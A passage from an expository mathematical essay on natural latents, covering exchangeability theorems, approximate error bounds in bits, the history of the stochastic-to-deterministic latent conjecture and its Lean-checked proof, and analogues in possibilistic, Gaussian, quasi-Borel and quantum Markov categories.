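We can therefore generate the tail of the table, then the tails of the rows and columns, and then the individual games. The Cauchy–Schwarz axiom matters most in the third result, which shows that the rule for predicting a row from the other rows does not change when we drop players, even though this rule has infinitely many random outputs. Chen and his co-authors could not prove the theorem without this axiom, even when they assumed distribution objects with almost-sure compatibility.

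Some of these latents give rise to natural latents in BorelStoch. Let one observable be the games between odd-numbered players and the other be the games between even-numbered players. The two groups have no players in common, so they are independent given α. Let G be the distribution of the whole table given α, which keeps only the part of α that affects the results. G still mediates between the two groups. Each group also determines G. For example, the games of player 1 against player 1, 3 against 3, and so on are independent given α, so their long-run frequencies give the distribution of a single game. Larger blocks of players give the distribution of any finite part of the table in the same way. G is therefore an exact natural latent.

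Within one row, the results form an exchangeable sequence, so an American's long-run rates of wins, draws and losses are a natural latent between the games against odd-numbered and even-numbered Europeans. But the row's latent may have to account for more than these rates. Suppose each player has style 0 or 1, chosen by a fair coin toss, and the American wins exactly when the two styles match. The styles then determine the whole table, but every American wins half of their games in the long run, whatever their style. The results in a single row are independent fair coin tosses, so the natural latent between its two halves is a constant.

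The table doesn't determine the styles either. Reversing every player's style leaves all the results the same, so given the whole table, each player is equally likely to have style 0 or 1. Alice and Bob can both explain the tournament with styles, each using exactly the latents in the theorem, but Alice's label for a player needn't be a function of Bob's label for that player. They do have to agree on which players share a style. Two Americans have identical rows if they share a style and opposite rows if they don't, so whether they share a style is a natural latent between their results against odd-numbered Europeans and their results against even-numbered ones.

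So the Aldous–Hoover theorem guarantees that a layered explanation exists, but not that two agents' layers correspond latent by latent. The layers also aren't successive summaries of one another. In the functional form, α is independent of every ξ_i, so we can't compute the global latent from a player's latent. The agents must also already agree on how to arrange the observations in rows and columns. If the players belonged to clubs, and the clubs to leagues, the symmetry would be different and we would need another theorem. Chen and his co-authors expect their methods to extend to such hierarchies, but they haven't yet proved it.

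## Random latents and approximate conditions

An infinite record of other tosses of the same coin is a stochastic natural latent. It determines the long-run frequency of heads, which is a natural latent, but it also contains randomness that the observed tosses don't reveal. Every exact stochastic natural latent splits this way, into a natural latent and noise. For finite variables, we found that an exact stochastic natural latent exists only if an exact natural latent does. The axioms give a more general proof and a way to construct the natural latent.

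### Removing the randomness

Let Λ be a stochastic natural latent over X1 and X2, and let m be the joint state of the observables. The two redundancy conditions provide arrows k1: X1 → Λ and k2: X2 → Λ with

m(x1, x2) k1(λ|x1) = m(x1, x2) k2(λ|x2).

Let T = k1♯(X1). This is the distribution of Λ given the first observable, treated as a value in PΛ. T is a natural latent:

1. *T is redundant.* By the equation above, generating Λ from X1 and generating it from X2 are almost surely equal. By almost-sure compatibility, the two predictions are also almost surely equal, so T = k1♯(X1) = k2♯(X2).
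2. *Λ adds only noise to T.* We can generate Λ by sampling from T, so X1 ⊥ Λ | T.
3. *Λ and T together mediate.* T is a function of X1, so X1 ⊥ X2 | Λ implies X1, T ⊥ X2 | Λ. Weak union then gives X1 ⊥ X2 | Λ, T.
4. *T mediates on its own.* Contraction combines steps 2 and 3 into X1 ⊥ X2, Λ | T, and decomposition lets us drop Λ.

In the crates example, let Λ be the letter S together with the result of an idle coin flip. If the first label shows letter 1, then Λ is "1, heads" or "1, tails" with probability 1/2 each. This prediction depends only on the letter, so T is equivalent to S.

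The proof uses conditionals and distribution objects with almost-sure compatibility, so it covers BorelStoch. As we did for minimal statistics, we can replace PΛ with a finite set of labels in FinStoch and with the means of the predictions in Gauss.

We can also assume causality instead of conditionals, which extends the result to Stoch. The proof uses conditionals twice. Step 3 uses them for weak union, but a mediator determines every redundant latent, so Λ determines T, and adding T to Λ changes nothing. Step 2 uses them to get an arrow from T back to X1. We can instead build this arrow by sampling Λ from T and then generating X1 from Λ, as Bob's model does. The proof of the exact theorem is therefore purely formal, with no probability calculations.

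### Errors measured in bits

Applications need a version of these results that tolerates errors. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/Q(y)),

which is 0 if P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. To measure how badly a distribution P fits a network, they take Q to be the product of each variable's conditional distribution given its parents, and calculate D(P‖Q).

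For the network Y ← X → Y, which expresses that Y is a function of X, we compare P(x, y) [y = y′] with P(x) P(y|x) P(y′|x). Only the terms with y = y′ count, and for those the ratio is 1/P(y|x). The divergence is therefore

−Σ P(x, y) log₂ P(y|x) = H(Y|X),

the uncertainty about Y that remains once we know X. The other conditions also reduce to familiar quantities:

| Condition on Λ | Error |
| --- | --- |
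| Mediator | I(X1; X2\|Λ) |
| Redundant | H(Λ\|X1) and H(Λ\|X2) |
| Stochastic version of redundant | I(Λ; X2\|X1) and I(Λ; X1\|X2) |

Each rule for rewriting networks has a corresponding rule for its errors. The error rules follow from splitting the divergence into one term per variable. Each term measures how much the earlier variables that are not the variable's parents would help predict it.

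- If every distribution that fits one network exactly also fits a second, then the error on the second is at most the error on the first.
- The error on a spliced network is at most the sum of the errors on the originals, because each of its terms comes from one of them and no term is negative.
- If we attach a copy of Y to X, the error grows by at most H(Y|X).

For the mediator theorem, we start from a mediator with error ε_med and attach one copy of R to each observable, at a cost of at most ε_red each. Dropping the observables adds nothing, so

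H(R|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

A footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low remaining entropy in Y given X implies that some function of X equals Y with high probability. It does for variables with finitely many values, because the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the entropy in bits. The converse fails when Y has many possible values. If a guess about a million random bits is right 99.9% of the time but carries no information about them the rest of the time, about 1,000 bits of entropy remain.

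### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with an agent, Carol, who thinks that a coin's bias is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and computes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. Let R be the median of the first batch. The first batch determines R, and the second nearly does, because the medians usually match. A short program gives the remaining uncertainty about R, given the second batch, as 0.058 bits. As a check, a batch of 1,000 flips estimates the bias to within about 0.03. R is therefore uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of 1/2, which has probability 0.06, and then the uncertainty is at most 1 bit.

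With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Since one of the two redundancy errors is exactly 0, tracking them separately improves the bound to 0.058 bits. The true uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, according to a normal approximation.

Wentworth and Lorell note that their bounds get worse as the number of observables grows, so treating each of 1,000 die rolls as a separate observable gives a poor bound. Treating them as two observables, each a batch of 500 rolls, should give a much better one.

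The same two batches show why the exact construction of T does not extend to the approximate case. The bias is a stochastic natural latent with redundancy errors of about half a bit each. T is the distribution of the bias given the first batch, so it depends on the exact number of heads in that batch. Seeing 612 heads gives almost the same distribution as seeing 615, but the two distributions are different values in PΛ. Given the second batch, about 6 bits of uncertainty about T remain, and this number grows with the size of the batches while the errors of the bias stay near half a bit. An approximate theorem therefore has to merge similar distributions, and it is difficult to do this without losing too much information.

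### The resampling argument

The March 2025 version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper guaranteed only that one agent could faithfully express its latents in terms of the other's. Requiring latents to be functions of the observables gives a cleaner guarantee, but it could exclude cases that matter in practice. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that an approximate stochastic natural latent always implies an approximate deterministic one with comparable error, which would show that the requirement doesn't exclude such cases.

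In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a two-part proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The first part replaced Λ with a new latent Λ′, sampled from the distribution of Λ given X2. Once we know X2, X1 can't help predict Λ′, so one redundancy error is 0. The second part considered latents for which we can't reduce one error without increasing another. If such a latent has a redundancy error of 0, any two of its values that can occur with the same observation give identical predictions, so we can merge them without increasing any error. After all these mergers, the latent is a function of the observables.

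The first part relied on a theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The theorem stated that if both of Λ's redundancy errors are at most ε, then the other redundancy error of Λ′ is at most 9ε. To prove this, the post first scaled all the errors down by reporting Λ only occasionally and a blank the rest of the time. For small errors, it then approximated the divergence by a squared Euclidean distance between square roots of probabilities. Three steps of length √ε cover a distance of at most 3√ε, which gives 9ε when squared.

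Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, who had intended to try for the bounty, found the flaw after working through the proof for about 20 hours. The approximation requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1, but reporting Λ less often shrinks both probabilities without changing their ratio.

We can see how resampling fails in a small example. Let X1 and X2 be bits with these probabilities, where c is tiny:

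| X1 | X2 | Probability | Λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 with a small probability f |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 − c | always 0 |
| 0 | 1 | c | always 0 |

Λ depends only on X1, so one redundancy error is 0. The other is about 1.44cf bits. If we resample Λ from X2, it can be 1 even when X1 = 0. Someone who knows that X1 = 0 can then infer from Λ = 1 that X2 = 1, which had probability only 2c. The error is then about cf log₂(1/(2c)) bits. For c = 0.0000005, this is about 14 times the original error, and the ratio grows without limit as c shrinks. The theorem assumes that every combination is possible. Some are impossible here, but giving them far smaller positive probabilities barely changes these numbers.

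Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the proof. Their translation theorem was not affected, because its proof is about latents that are functions of the observables. But the failure removed the argument that considering only such latents loses nothing important.

### Searching for a counterexample and a proof

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) describe their attempts to prove the conjecture another way. They compare latents by the sum of their three errors. A constant has total error I(X1; X2), a copy of X1 has H(X1|X2), and a copy of X2 has H(X2|X1). The best deterministic latent therefore has a total error no larger than the smallest of these three.

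Harwood and Gillen hoped to show that every stochastic latent has an error of at least a fixed fraction of that minimum, which would prove the conjecture. But a reader pointed out a counterexample with the same structure as our crates. In it, all three numbers are 1 bit, but the letter is a natural latent with no error. Another approach was to write a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. Because the divergence is convex, this gives an upper bound on the stochastic error, but the proof needs a lower bound.

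Randomness can reduce the error, as in the example of the two bits that agree 90% of the time. When the bits agree, let Λ equal their common value with probability 0.96 and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, let Λ be a fair coin flip. Its redundancy errors are 0.105 bits each and its mediation error is 0.059 bits, for a total of 0.269. The best function of the two bits is a copy of either one, which has a total error of 0.469 bits, about 1.75 times as much.

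Harwood and Gillen found numerically that the best latents for two fair bits have this form. As they varied how often the bits agree, the ratio peaked at about 1.82. They have almost proved that this is the maximum for fair bits, but haven't ruled out a better stochastic latent elsewhere. Extensive searches over other distributions, including variables with three values, found no higher ratio. They considered this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture.

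### The new proof

A note at the top of the 2025 post now links to a new proof, which David Lorell published in August 2026. Lorell spent about a month working with language models, which wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs. The theorem states that there is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

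I(X1; X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C · [I(X1; X2|Λ) + I(Λ; X2|X1) + I(Λ; X1|X2)]

for every latent Λ. The same Γ works for every Λ, and the theorem doesn't require every pair of values to be possible.

The first proof gave C = 1771. Later computer-checked proofs reduced this to 698 and then to 96, and another showed that C must be at least 1.948. A further proof covers any number of observables, with a constant that depends on the number. Another researcher had independently formalised the conjecture and connected the proof to that version, which is good evidence that Lean checked the intended statement. Lorell's proof is too unwieldy to present in ordinary prose, and Lorell hopes that a proof with a smaller constant will give more insight.

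The size of C limits the theorem's practical use. For the two batches of 1,000 flips, the bias has a total error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a function with an error of at most 96 bits, but a constant function has an error of only about 3.9 bits. The theorem's bound improves on a constant function only when the stochastic error is much smaller than the mutual information between the observables.

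The theorem also bounds only the sum of the errors. No fixed factor C guarantees a function that mediates at least as well as Λ and has redundancy errors at most C times as large. Suppose that, for the two bits that agree 90% of the time, Λ reports X1 one time in ten and a blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 0.478 bits and its redundancy errors add up to 0.047 bits. A constant function mediates worse, with an error of 0.531 bits, and every other function of the bits has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, ten times as much as Λ. If Λ reports X1 one time in a hundred, the ratio is a hundred. Bounding the sum avoids this problem, because a constant function's total error of 0.531 bits is close to the original Λ's 0.525 bits.

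### Agents who almost agree

All these bounds assume that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the distribution of the observables. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that the results can fail if Alice and Bob only nearly agree.

Suppose X1 and X2 are strings of a million random bits, the input and output of a communication channel. Alice is almost certain that the channel works perfectly and that X2 = X1. Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and that the strings are independent. Each gives the other's hypothesis probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so the divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction.

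For Alice, X1 is a natural latent with an error of about a billionth of a bit, which comes only from the tiny chance that X2 carries no information about X1. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent with about the same error. The two latents differ by a million bits, even though both are almost exactly natural and the agents' distributions diverge by only 50 bits. Longer strings can make the difference exponentially larger than the divergence.

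This may not be a defect in the theory. In a comment on the post, one reader argued that a small amount of evidence should sometimes change a model drastically, as when a short paper decides between two theories of the brain. And 50 bits is small only compared with a million. To reach even odds, Bob needs evidence that favours the working channel by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and to reach Alice's opinion, a factor of about 10³⁰. Other readers suggested that Kullback–Leibler divergence is the wrong measure of agreement here.

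Resampling partly repairs the result. In this example, Alice and Bob can each use a latent made by redrawing each string from its conditional distribution given the other string. They still disagree about how likely each value of the latent is, but given a value, their predictions about the strings differ by only about 100 bits on average. Wentworth and Lorell prove a general bound of this kind, but it gets worse as the number of observables grows, and they call it mediocre.

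### Divergences in a Markov category

The axioms of a Markov category only say when two arrows are equal. Perrone (2022), in *Markov Categories and Entropy*, adds a way to measure how far apart they are. Every pair of arrows with the same source and target gets a divergence, which is 0 if the arrows are equal. It must satisfy

D(g∘f ‖ g′∘f′) ≤ D(f‖f′) + D(g‖g′),

and the same inequality for arrows side by side. The distance between two diagrams of the same shape is then at most the sum of the distances between their boxes. In particular, adding the same box to two diagrams can't move them further apart. This generalises the *data processing inequality*, which says that processing two distributions in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart.

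Kullback–Leibler divergence satisfies these conditions in FinStoch if we define the divergence between two arrows as the largest value over all inputs. So does *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

Perrone then defines the entropy of a state p as its distance from being deterministic, which is the divergence between copying its output and running it twice:

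H(p) = D(copy∘p ‖ p ⊗ p).

With Kullback–Leibler divergence, this is Shannon's entropy. With total variation, it is 1 − Σ p(x)², the probability that two independent draws differ, which ecologists use to measure diversity. Perrone similarly defines conditional entropy as distance from almost sure determinism, and conditional mutual information as distance from conditional independence.

Wentworth and Lorell do the same calculation when they derive H(Y|X) from the network Y ← X → Y. Their diagram expresses almost sure determinism, and its error is the divergence between the two sides of the categorical equation. Their errors therefore follow from the exact definitions once we choose Kullback–Leibler divergence.

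The choice causes a problem for continuous latents. Perrone shows that these entropies take their maximum value for every distribution that gives each single point probability 0. For Shannon's entropy, the maximum is infinity. A coin's bias therefore has infinite redundancy error after any finite number of flips, even though its stochastic redundancy error between two equal batches is only about half a bit. We have to round the bias before we can call it approximately redundant. Perrone takes this as a sign that measurable spaces don't contain enough information about continuous variables, because they don't specify which points are close together.

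### Which approximate theorems follow

Total variation satisfies the triangle inequality, which is enough to adapt the four-step proof of the mediator theorem to approximate conditions. Let ε be the distance between Bob's state and the state we get by generating both observables separately from Λ. Let δ be the probability that Alice's two readings f1(X1) and f2(X2) differ. As before, h1 and h2 are the arrows from Λ to Alice's latent through X1 and X2, respectively.

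1. Reading X1 once and copying the result is within δ of reading both observables. If the category has conditionals, this remains true when we include Λ, because we can generate Λ by adding the same box to both diagrams.
2. Reading both observables is within ε of applying h1 and h2 separately to Λ.
3. Replacing h2 by h1 costs at most δ.

So running h1 once and copying its output is within ε + 2δ of running it twice, which means that if we translate the same value of Bob's latent twice, the results differ with probability at most ε + 2δ. In Carol's example, the two medians differ about 1.8% of the time, so the bound is 3.6%, while the true value is 1.8%. The bound has the same form as Wentworth and Lorell's, but its proof uses only the triangle inequality, conditionals and the rule about adding boxes.

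Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so this proof doesn't give the bound in bits. Wentworth and Lorell's proof instead splits a divergence into a sum of average terms, one for each variable. Perrone's inequality for composed arrows uses the worst input, so an input with probability 10⁻⁹ can make the bound infinite. Perrone also defines conditional divergences, which depend on a state as well as on the arrows, but we would still have to assume the exact splitting rule to derive the bound in bits.

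One result about resampling shows how the two ingredients fit together. In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, the authors prove a weaker statement that survives the counterexamples. Let P be the original joint distribution of the observables and Λ. Let Q be the distribution after resampling Λ from X1, and let S be the distribution after resampling it from X2. Let R be the result of doing both, first from X1 and then from X2. Then

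D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

Resampling Λ from X2 has the same effect on the joint distribution as keeping X2 and Λ and redrawing X1 from X2. This operation turns P into S and Q into R, so D(S‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) by the rule about adding boxes. For total variation, the triangle inequality then completes the proof. For Kullback–Leibler divergence, the proof uses the identity D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R), which holds here because S and R both generate Λ from X2 alone, and S does so with P's conditional distribution.

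Perrone's *Categorical Information Geometry* gives a similar result for couplings, which helps when we glue two agents' models together. Both divergences satisfy the inequality for composition in the category of couplings, where composing means forming the conditional product and discarding the middle variable. If we slightly change the dependence between each agent's latent and the observables, but keep the distribution of each latent and of the observables fixed, the joint distribution of the two latents changes by at most the sum of the two changes.

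The theorem about stochastic and deterministic latents doesn't follow in this way. Its exact proof depends on almost-sure compatibility, which ensures that equal predictions of Λ give equal values of T. The approximate version would need similar predictions to give similar values of T. But point masses at two different values in PΛ have total variation distance 1 and infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence, however similar the distributions those values represent. For example, a fair coin and a coin with bias 0.501 are hard to tell apart by tossing, but an agent who records the bias exactly treats them as completely different values. We could instead measure distance in PΛ by how similar the distributions are, but then a small distance would not imply a small entropy H(T|X2), which the definition of an approximate natural latent requires.

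## Settings other than measure theory

A proof from axioms applies wherever the axioms hold, but its terms can mean different things in different settings. A latent might be a restriction on which labels can occur together, a combination of measurements, a name inside a program, or a piece of code. Depending on the setting, the theorems about latents restate known results, need a new proof, or are false.

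### Possibility without probability

Suppose Alice and Bob know which pairs of labels can occur on the crates, but not how often each pair occurs. The Markov category for this kind of knowledge is SetMulti, which Fritz cites as an example that has little to do with probability. Its objects are sets, and an arrow f: X → Y assigns to each x a nonempty set f(x) of possible outputs. When we compose two arrows, the possible final outputs are those reachable through some intermediate value. An arrow is deterministic exactly when every f(x) has a single element.

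Most of the axioms are easy to check:

- SetMulti has conditionals. Given a set of possible pairs, the conditional assigns to each possible x the set of all y that can occur with it. SetMulti is therefore causal and positive.
- It has distribution objects with almost-sure compatibility.
- It lacks countable Kolmogorov products. The set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s and the set of those with finitely many 1s look the same at any finite group of positions, so the finite parts don't determine the whole.

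We can draw the joint state of the observables as a grid, with a row for each value of X1, a column for each value of X2, and a mark on each allowed pair. Given a value of a mediator, any row that is still possible can occur with any column that is still possible, so the possible pairs form a rectangle, meaning all pairs from some set of rows and some set of columns. Together, these rectangles cover the allowed pairs, and they may overlap. If the latent is also redundant, each row and each column belongs to only one rectangle. A natural latent therefore exists exactly when the allowed pairs form rectangles that share no rows and no columns. Equivalently, whenever three corners of a rectangle are allowed, so is the fourth. The original crates meet this condition, with one rectangle for each letter.

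It isn't enough for the rectangles to have no pairs in common. Suppose the allowed pairs are (a, 1), (a, 2) and (b, 2):

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X1 = a | allowed | allowed |
| X1 = b | impossible | allowed |

This could describe a printer that sometimes fades a 1 into a 0 on the second crate but never turns a 0 into a 1. Suppose Alice uses X1 as her latent, which divides the allowed pairs into two rows, and Bob uses X2, which divides them into two columns. Both latents mediate, but neither determines the other. A smallest mediator would be a function of each, so it would have the same value at (a, 1) and (a, 2), which share a row, and at (a, 2) and (b, 2), which share a column. It would therefore be constant, but a constant could mediate only if (b, 1) were also allowed. Allowing random latents doesn't help, because SetMulti satisfies the axioms we used to remove the randomness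 from a stochastic natural latent, so any stochastic natural latent would give us a deterministic one.

If we start with probabilities and then forget everything except which outcomes are possible, a natural latent remains natural. The reverse can fail, as three versions of the printer show:

| The second crate's letter | Natural latent if we know only what is possible | Natural latent if we know the probabilities |
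| --- | --- | --- |
| always matches the first | the letter | the letter |
| may fade from 1 to 0 | none | none |
| is wrong one time in ten | a constant | none |

In the last row, every pair is possible. An agent who knows only that has no dependence to explain, so a constant is enough.

A mediator determines every redundant latent even when we know only which values are possible. Our first proof for finite variables relied only on which values can occur together, so without the condition about positive probability, it is also a proof for SetMulti and works for sets of any size.

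### Repeated observations without frequencies

De Finetti's theorem does not carry over. One of its proofs uses the Cauchy–Schwarz axiom of Chen and colleagues, which lets us infer that two arrows agree by comparing pairs of outputs from the same hidden input. In SetMulti, this inference can fail. Suppose the hidden input can be 1, 2 or 3:

| Hidden input | f allows | g allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
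| 1 | a or b | only a |
| 2 | only a | a or b |
| 3 | a or b | a or b |

All four pairs of outputs are possible whether we use f twice, g twice, or f and g once each. The axiom would therefore make f and g equal on every possible input, but they differ on inputs 1 and 2. The possible pairs are the same in all three cases only because of input 3. Without it, using f and g once each could never produce (b, b), while using f twice could. The proof of the axiom in Stoch subtracts one probability from another and squares the result, but sets of possibilities have no counterpart to subtraction.

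De Finetti's theorem itself is also false in SetMulti. Suppose we know that an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s contains exactly one 1, but not where it is. Permuting finitely many positions doesn't change the set of possible sequences. If the theorem held, a latent would select a set of allowed values, and each position could independently take any value in that set. The possible sequences would then be only the all-0 sequence, only the all-1 sequence, or every sequence of 0s and 1s. No union of these sets is the set of sequences with exactly one 1.

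A natural latent still exists between the odd-numbered and even-numbered positions, namely which half contains the 1. We can determine this from either half, and once we know it, the two halves are independent because one of them is all 0s.

Between possibility and probability, we can rank outcomes by how plausible they are. Fritz and colleagues mention tables whose entries are real numbers or −∞, with maximum in place of addition and addition in place of multiplication. We can read each entry as a plausibility score for an output given an input. The most plausible output for each input scores 0, less plausible ones score below 0, and impossible ones score −∞. When we compose two arrows, an outcome gets the highest total score of any route to it. These tables are causal, so the theorem about mediators holds.

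Suppose matching letters score 0 and mismatched letters score −3. Every pair is possible, so any redundant latent is constant. If a constant mediated, each pair's score would be the sum of a score for the first letter and a score for the second. The two matching pairs would then have the same total as the two mismatched pairs, but the totals are 0 and −6. So there is no natural latent, as is also true when we know the probabilities. Scores can therefore reveal a dependence that isn't visible in the list of possible pairs.

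### Gaussian variables

In Gauss, as we have seen, conditioning is linear regression. Comfort and Lemay (2025), in *From Moore-Penrose to Markov via Gauss*, study how to condition in this category and in generalisations of it. For observables with mean 0, let C11 and C22 be their covariance matrices, and let C12 and C21 contain the covariances between them. The conditional of X2 given X1 is then

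X2 = C21 C11° X1 + noise with covariance C22 − C21 C11° C12.

Here C11° is the *Moore–Penrose inverse*, which exists for every real matrix, including those with no ordinary inverse. We need it for natural latents because if both observables determine the same non-constant quantity, their joint covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse. For example, suppose X1 and X2 are the same number, with variance 1, and the latent is that number. The formula then predicts the latent from the average of the observables, ½X1 + ½X2. Using X1 alone gives a different arrow that is almost surely equal. Comfort and Lemay characterise all the conditionals, and the Moore–Penrose inverse gives a canonical one.

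To find out when a natural latent exists, we can use *canonical correlations*. Choose a linear combination of the variables in X1 and one of the variables in X2 whose correlation is as large as possible. Then choose another pair in the same way, uncorrelated with the first, and continue. This rewrites the observables as lists of variables U1, U2, … and V1, V2, …, each with variance 1, where Ui is correlated only with Vi. Let ρi be that correlation, which lies between 0 and 1. (If one list is longer, the variables left over are uncorrelated with everything else.)

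An exact natural latent exists if and only if every ρi is 0 or 1:

1. If every ρi is 0 or 1, let Λ consist of the Ui with ρi = 1. Since Ui = Vi for these pairs, both observables determine Λ. The remaining variables are uncorrelated, and since they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent.
2. Conversely, suppose Λ is redundant. Deterministic arrows in Gauss are linear up to a constant, so each part of Λ gives an equation Σ aiUi = Σ biVi, again up to a constant. The variance of the difference is the sum of the terms ai² + bi² − 2ρiaibi, together with the squares of any coefficients on leftover variables. None of these is negative, so all of them must be 0. If ρi is less than 1, this forces ai = bi = 0. Λ therefore ignores every pair whose correlation is less than 1, and any such pair with a correlation above 0 remains dependent once we know Λ.

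For example, suppose two weather stations measure the same temperature T with errors N1 and N2, where all three are independent and have variance 1. The readings T + N1 and T + N2 have correlation ½, so there is no natural latent if the stations report only their readings. If each station also reports its own error, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0. We can then subtract either station's error from its reading to get T, the natural latent.

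Allowing nonlinear latents wouldn't change the criterion. Once we know the values of the pairs with correlation 1, any values of the remaining variables in one observable can occur with any values in the other, so there is nothing else that both observables determine.

Comfort and Lemay's construction also gives new Markov categories for complex and quaternionic variables. The noise has to be *proper*, which in the complex case means that rotating it about its mean leaves its distribution unchanged. Both categories have conditionals, so every result that needs only conditionals holds in them. The theorem about mediators adds little here, because the theorem for BorelStoch already covers these variables: a complex number is made up of two real numbers and a quaternion of four. The categorical version does add that the translation from Bob's latent to Alice's is linear over the complex numbers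 or the quaternions.

### Private names

The theorem about mediators can fail in quasi-Borel spaces. These spaces are useful for modeling programs, which often pass functions to each other, because such a model needs random functions. Measurable spaces are a poor fit because the operation that applies a function on the real line to an input can't be made measurable, as Robert Aumann proved. Quasi-Borel spaces avoid this problem by specifying which maps from the real line into a space count as random elements.

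Many programming languages have a command, such as gensym in LISP, that generates a fresh name, one different from every name already in use. Suppose a program generates a name x and returns a function that tests whether its input equals x, without revealing x. Other programs can't distinguish this function from one that always answers "false", because they can't find the one input that gives "true". Fritz and colleagues connect this to our earlier example of a random one-element set that has the same distribution as the empty set. The test for x corresponds to the set that contains only x, and the function that always answers "false" to the empty set.

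This violates positivity. On its own, the test for x counts as deterministic because it has the same distribution as a fixed function, but it is not independent of x. Positivity fails in every non-trivial model of name generation in which private names can't be detected. Stark constructed such a model that doesn't involve probability.

The proof of the theorem about mediators breaks at its second step, where we add Bob's latent. In our earlier counterexample, Alice's two readings differed given Bob's latent, but each of them was still deterministic. With one more coin toss, Bob's latent doesn't determine Alice's at all:

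1. Let Bob's latent be a fresh name x.
2. Toss a coin. If it lands heads, let X1 be the test for x. If it lands tails, let X1 be the function that always answers "false".
3. Let X2 always be the function that answers "false".

Bob's latent mediates, because we generate X1 and X2 from it separately. Without x, the observables have the same joint distribution as two copies of the function that always returns "false". Alice can therefore use the function itself as her latent and read it from either observable, so her latent is redundant. But given x, the function she reads from X1 returns "true" on x with probability ½, so her latent is still random given Bob's.

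The theorem holds if the observables and Alice's latent take values in standard Borel spaces, even if Bob's latent is a function. In quasi-Borel spaces, a single random number generates the observables and Bob's latent together. If Alice's readings agree for almost every pair of observations, they also agree for almost every value of that number, so they still agree when we include Bob's latent. The theorem can fail only if the observables or latents can hide information, as functions can.

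### Quantum systems

Quantum systems violate an even more basic rule, that swapping two copies makes no difference. *Involutive Markov categories and the quantum de Finetti theorem* (Fritz and Lorenzin, 2023) represents a system by the algebra of its measurable quantities, and a process by a map between algebras in the opposite direction. For an ordinary variable, copying turns a pair of functions a and b into their product, because evaluating a on one copy of x and b on the other gives a(x)b(x). The paper defines copying for quantum systems in the same way, as the arrow that corresponds to multiplication. But in quantum mechanics ab and ba can differ, so swapping the copies can change the result.

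An *involutive Markov category* replaces the old rule with a weaker one. Every arrow φ has a partner, which for algebras is given by

φ̄(a) = φ(a*)*,

where * generalises complex conjugation. Since (ab)* = b*a*, the partner of copying is copying followed by a swap. If every arrow is its own partner, we get back the definition of an ordinary Markov category.

No physical device can copy a quantum system in this way. Fritz and Lorenzin therefore single out a smaller collection of arrows, which they call a *picture*. In their main example, the picture consists of the *completely positive* maps, which represent physical processes. We can still use copying in diagrams and calculations, but it lies outside the picture unless the system is classical.

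This is a problem for both halves of the definition of a natural latent. A mediator has to send a copy of its value to each observable, which a quantum latent can't do. For the same reason, Bob can't simply use X1 as his latent. Redundancy requires two readings to be almost surely equal, but Fritz and Lorenzin find four definitions of almost sure equality that agree for classical systems but not for quantum ones.

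A latent can be classical even when the observables are quantum. It mediates if the two systems are independent given its value. By definition, two systems are entangled if no classical latent mediates between them. For example, two particles can be in an entangled state in which measuring both along the same axis always gives opposite results. Swapping the particles leaves this state unchanged, so, as with the two balls drawn from an urn, the symmetry of a finite system doesn't guarantee a mediator.

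With infinitely many systems, it does. Erling Størmer's quantum de Finetti theorem says that if permuting finitely many systems leaves their joint state ω unchanged, then

ω = ∫ ρ ⊗ ρ ⊗ ρ ⊗ ⋯ μ(dρ).

We can therefore choose a single-system state ρ at random and prepare every system independently in that state. The latent ρ is classical, even though the systems are not. Fritz and Lorenzin prove a stronger theorem, in which the sequence may also be correlated with another system, and they show that the two cannot be entangled. Their theorem covers both standard ways to combine infinite-dimensional algebras. The space of all states ρ plays the role that the distribution object PX plays for classical variables. Unlike the results for SetMulti and Gauss, this theorem is new and doesn't follow from the classical one.

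For systems with finitely many dimensions, such as the polarisation of a photon, we can derive a result about shared latents. Suppose one observable is the odd-numbered systems and the other is the even-numbered ones, and we measure every system in enough detail for the long-run frequencies to determine ρ. Each half of the results then determines ρ. If Bob has a classical latent that makes the two observables independent, it also makes their measurement results independent, so by the classical theorem it must determine ρ. This argument doesn't cover quantum latents, for which we would first need to define mediation.

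### Program length instead of probability

We saw earlier a version of the theorem about mediators that uses program length instead of entropy. A *Solomonoff inductor* is an idealised reasoner that predicts its data with programs and gives shorter ones more weight. In the forum post *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a Solomonoff inductor visits a foreign bar, points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender, also a Solomonoff inductor, serves what the customer expected, although neither has learned the other's categories from labelled examples.

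The post adapts natural latents to individual strings of data x1, …, xn to explain how two reasoners' categories can match. Both reasoners use the same computer, which runs a program Λ with an extra input φi to produce each xi.

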